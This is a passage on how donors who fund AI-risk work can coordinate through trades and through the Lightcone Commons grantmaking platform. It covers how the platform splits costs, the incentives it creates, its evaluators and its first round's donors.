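If funders A and B act separately, A funds research and B funds advocacy, and each gets 12 points from the two grants. If both fund security instead, each gets 16. Both can see that they are better off without comparing A's points with B's or agreeing on the price of a basis point, so trades can work even where the argument for equal prices fails.

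The gain is larger if the donors would otherwise work against each other. One donor might give $1 million to a campaign for strict limits on AI, while a second donor gives $1 million to a campaign against those limits. If the campaigns roughly cancel out, the donors would do better to spend their $2 million on something they both like, such as security.

Such deals depend on each donor being honest about what they would have done otherwise. Suppose B secretly planned to fund security anyway. Without the deal, A would have funded research and got 18 points, so the deal leaves A two points worse off. Donors who trade repeatedly, or who have long public records, are easier to trust.

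A trade can also get around a restriction. Suppose a foundation can't support a certain political group, which would remove risk at $80 million per basis point. A private donor plans to give $1 million to a research charity that removes risk at $200 million per basis point, the same price as the foundation's last grant. The foundation could offer to give the charity $1 million if the donor gives $1 million to the political group instead. Together, their $2 million would remove 0.0175 basis points instead of 0.01. But if the foundation avoids the group to protect its reputation, journalists may see little difference between funding the group and arranging for someone else to fund it. If the restriction is a legal one, the foundation would need a lawyer's advice before arranging the trade.

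### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, announced Lightcone Commons in 2026. It builds on the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process but is open to anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators and have their money allocated according to the evaluators' choices.

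When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose A has $10 million and wants the project to get $100,000, while B has $5 million and wants it to get $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, and so pays more in total than A despite having half the money.

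This reduces what a funder pays if it admits to liking a project, but the funder still has a reason to hide it. If A left the project off its list, B would pay the full $150,000 and A would keep $66,667 for other things. The risk for A is that B might drop the project too. Evaluators' rankings are also visible by default to everyone taking part, so other participants might question a donor who follows an evaluator on everything except the popular projects. Lightcone calls the rule imperfect but "good enough".

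Donors can change their budgets and rankings, and the others can respond. The round ends only when every donor has approved their own grants. Anyone who fails to pay within two months after that can't take part again. A donor can therefore agree to pay a share without much fear that the others will back out.

The platform also addresses the incentive to wait for other donors to fund a project first. A donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the project receives an award in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award refills the budget. Funding a project early therefore costs nothing if the other donors later agree that it was worth funding. If they don't, the budget loses the $10,000, unless donors choose to replace part of it.

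A donor who brings an evaluator can take part with two or three hours of work, while one who wants to choose projects personally should expect to spend about 50. The first option could help large funders who are short of staff. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, which would raise a price of $100 million per basis point to $105 million. Paying evaluators a percentage gives them a reason to attract as much money as possible, which they might do by being persuasive rather than by being right.

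No donor can block another's grant, so the platform doesn't prevent the unilateralist's curse. A donor can still fund a project after seeing five evaluators warn that it is dangerous. But the platform makes mistakes less likely, because evaluators can read and dispute each other's reasons before donors give any money.

Lightcone Commons does more to coordinate which projects donors fund than the price at which they stop funding. A ranking shows that an evaluator prefers one project to another, but not how much risk either would remove. Donor A's last grant might cost $300 million per basis point of risk removed and donor B's $100 million, and their rankings wouldn't show the difference. The donors could look for it by comparing projects near their cutoffs. If both agreed that the last project A funded was much worse than the first one B ran out of money for, A could fund B's project instead,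 and neither would have to state a price.

Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though he was about to become one of its paid evaluators. The others confirmed for the first round included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, Caleb Parikh and Habryka himself. Applications closed in August, and the platform has since announced that the first round's grants are decided. Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with these tentative contributions:

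| Donor | Planned for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

Most of these donors concentrate on AI, but Tallinn has previously also funded longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. Nonprofits, companies and individuals could apply, and evaluators could recommend groups that hadn't. The platform also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so its donors could consider projects that another funder couldn't afford.

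Tallinn's condition gave the other donors a reason not to wait. They planned to contribute about $14.3 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz. Without his money, the remaining $9.3 million would have been too little to meet the condition, and the round could have shrunk from about $24 million to $9 million. Moskovitz could therefore claim that his $5 million secured $15 million for the round. Tallinn could claim that his offer drew in some of the same money, so adding the two claims together would count that money twice.
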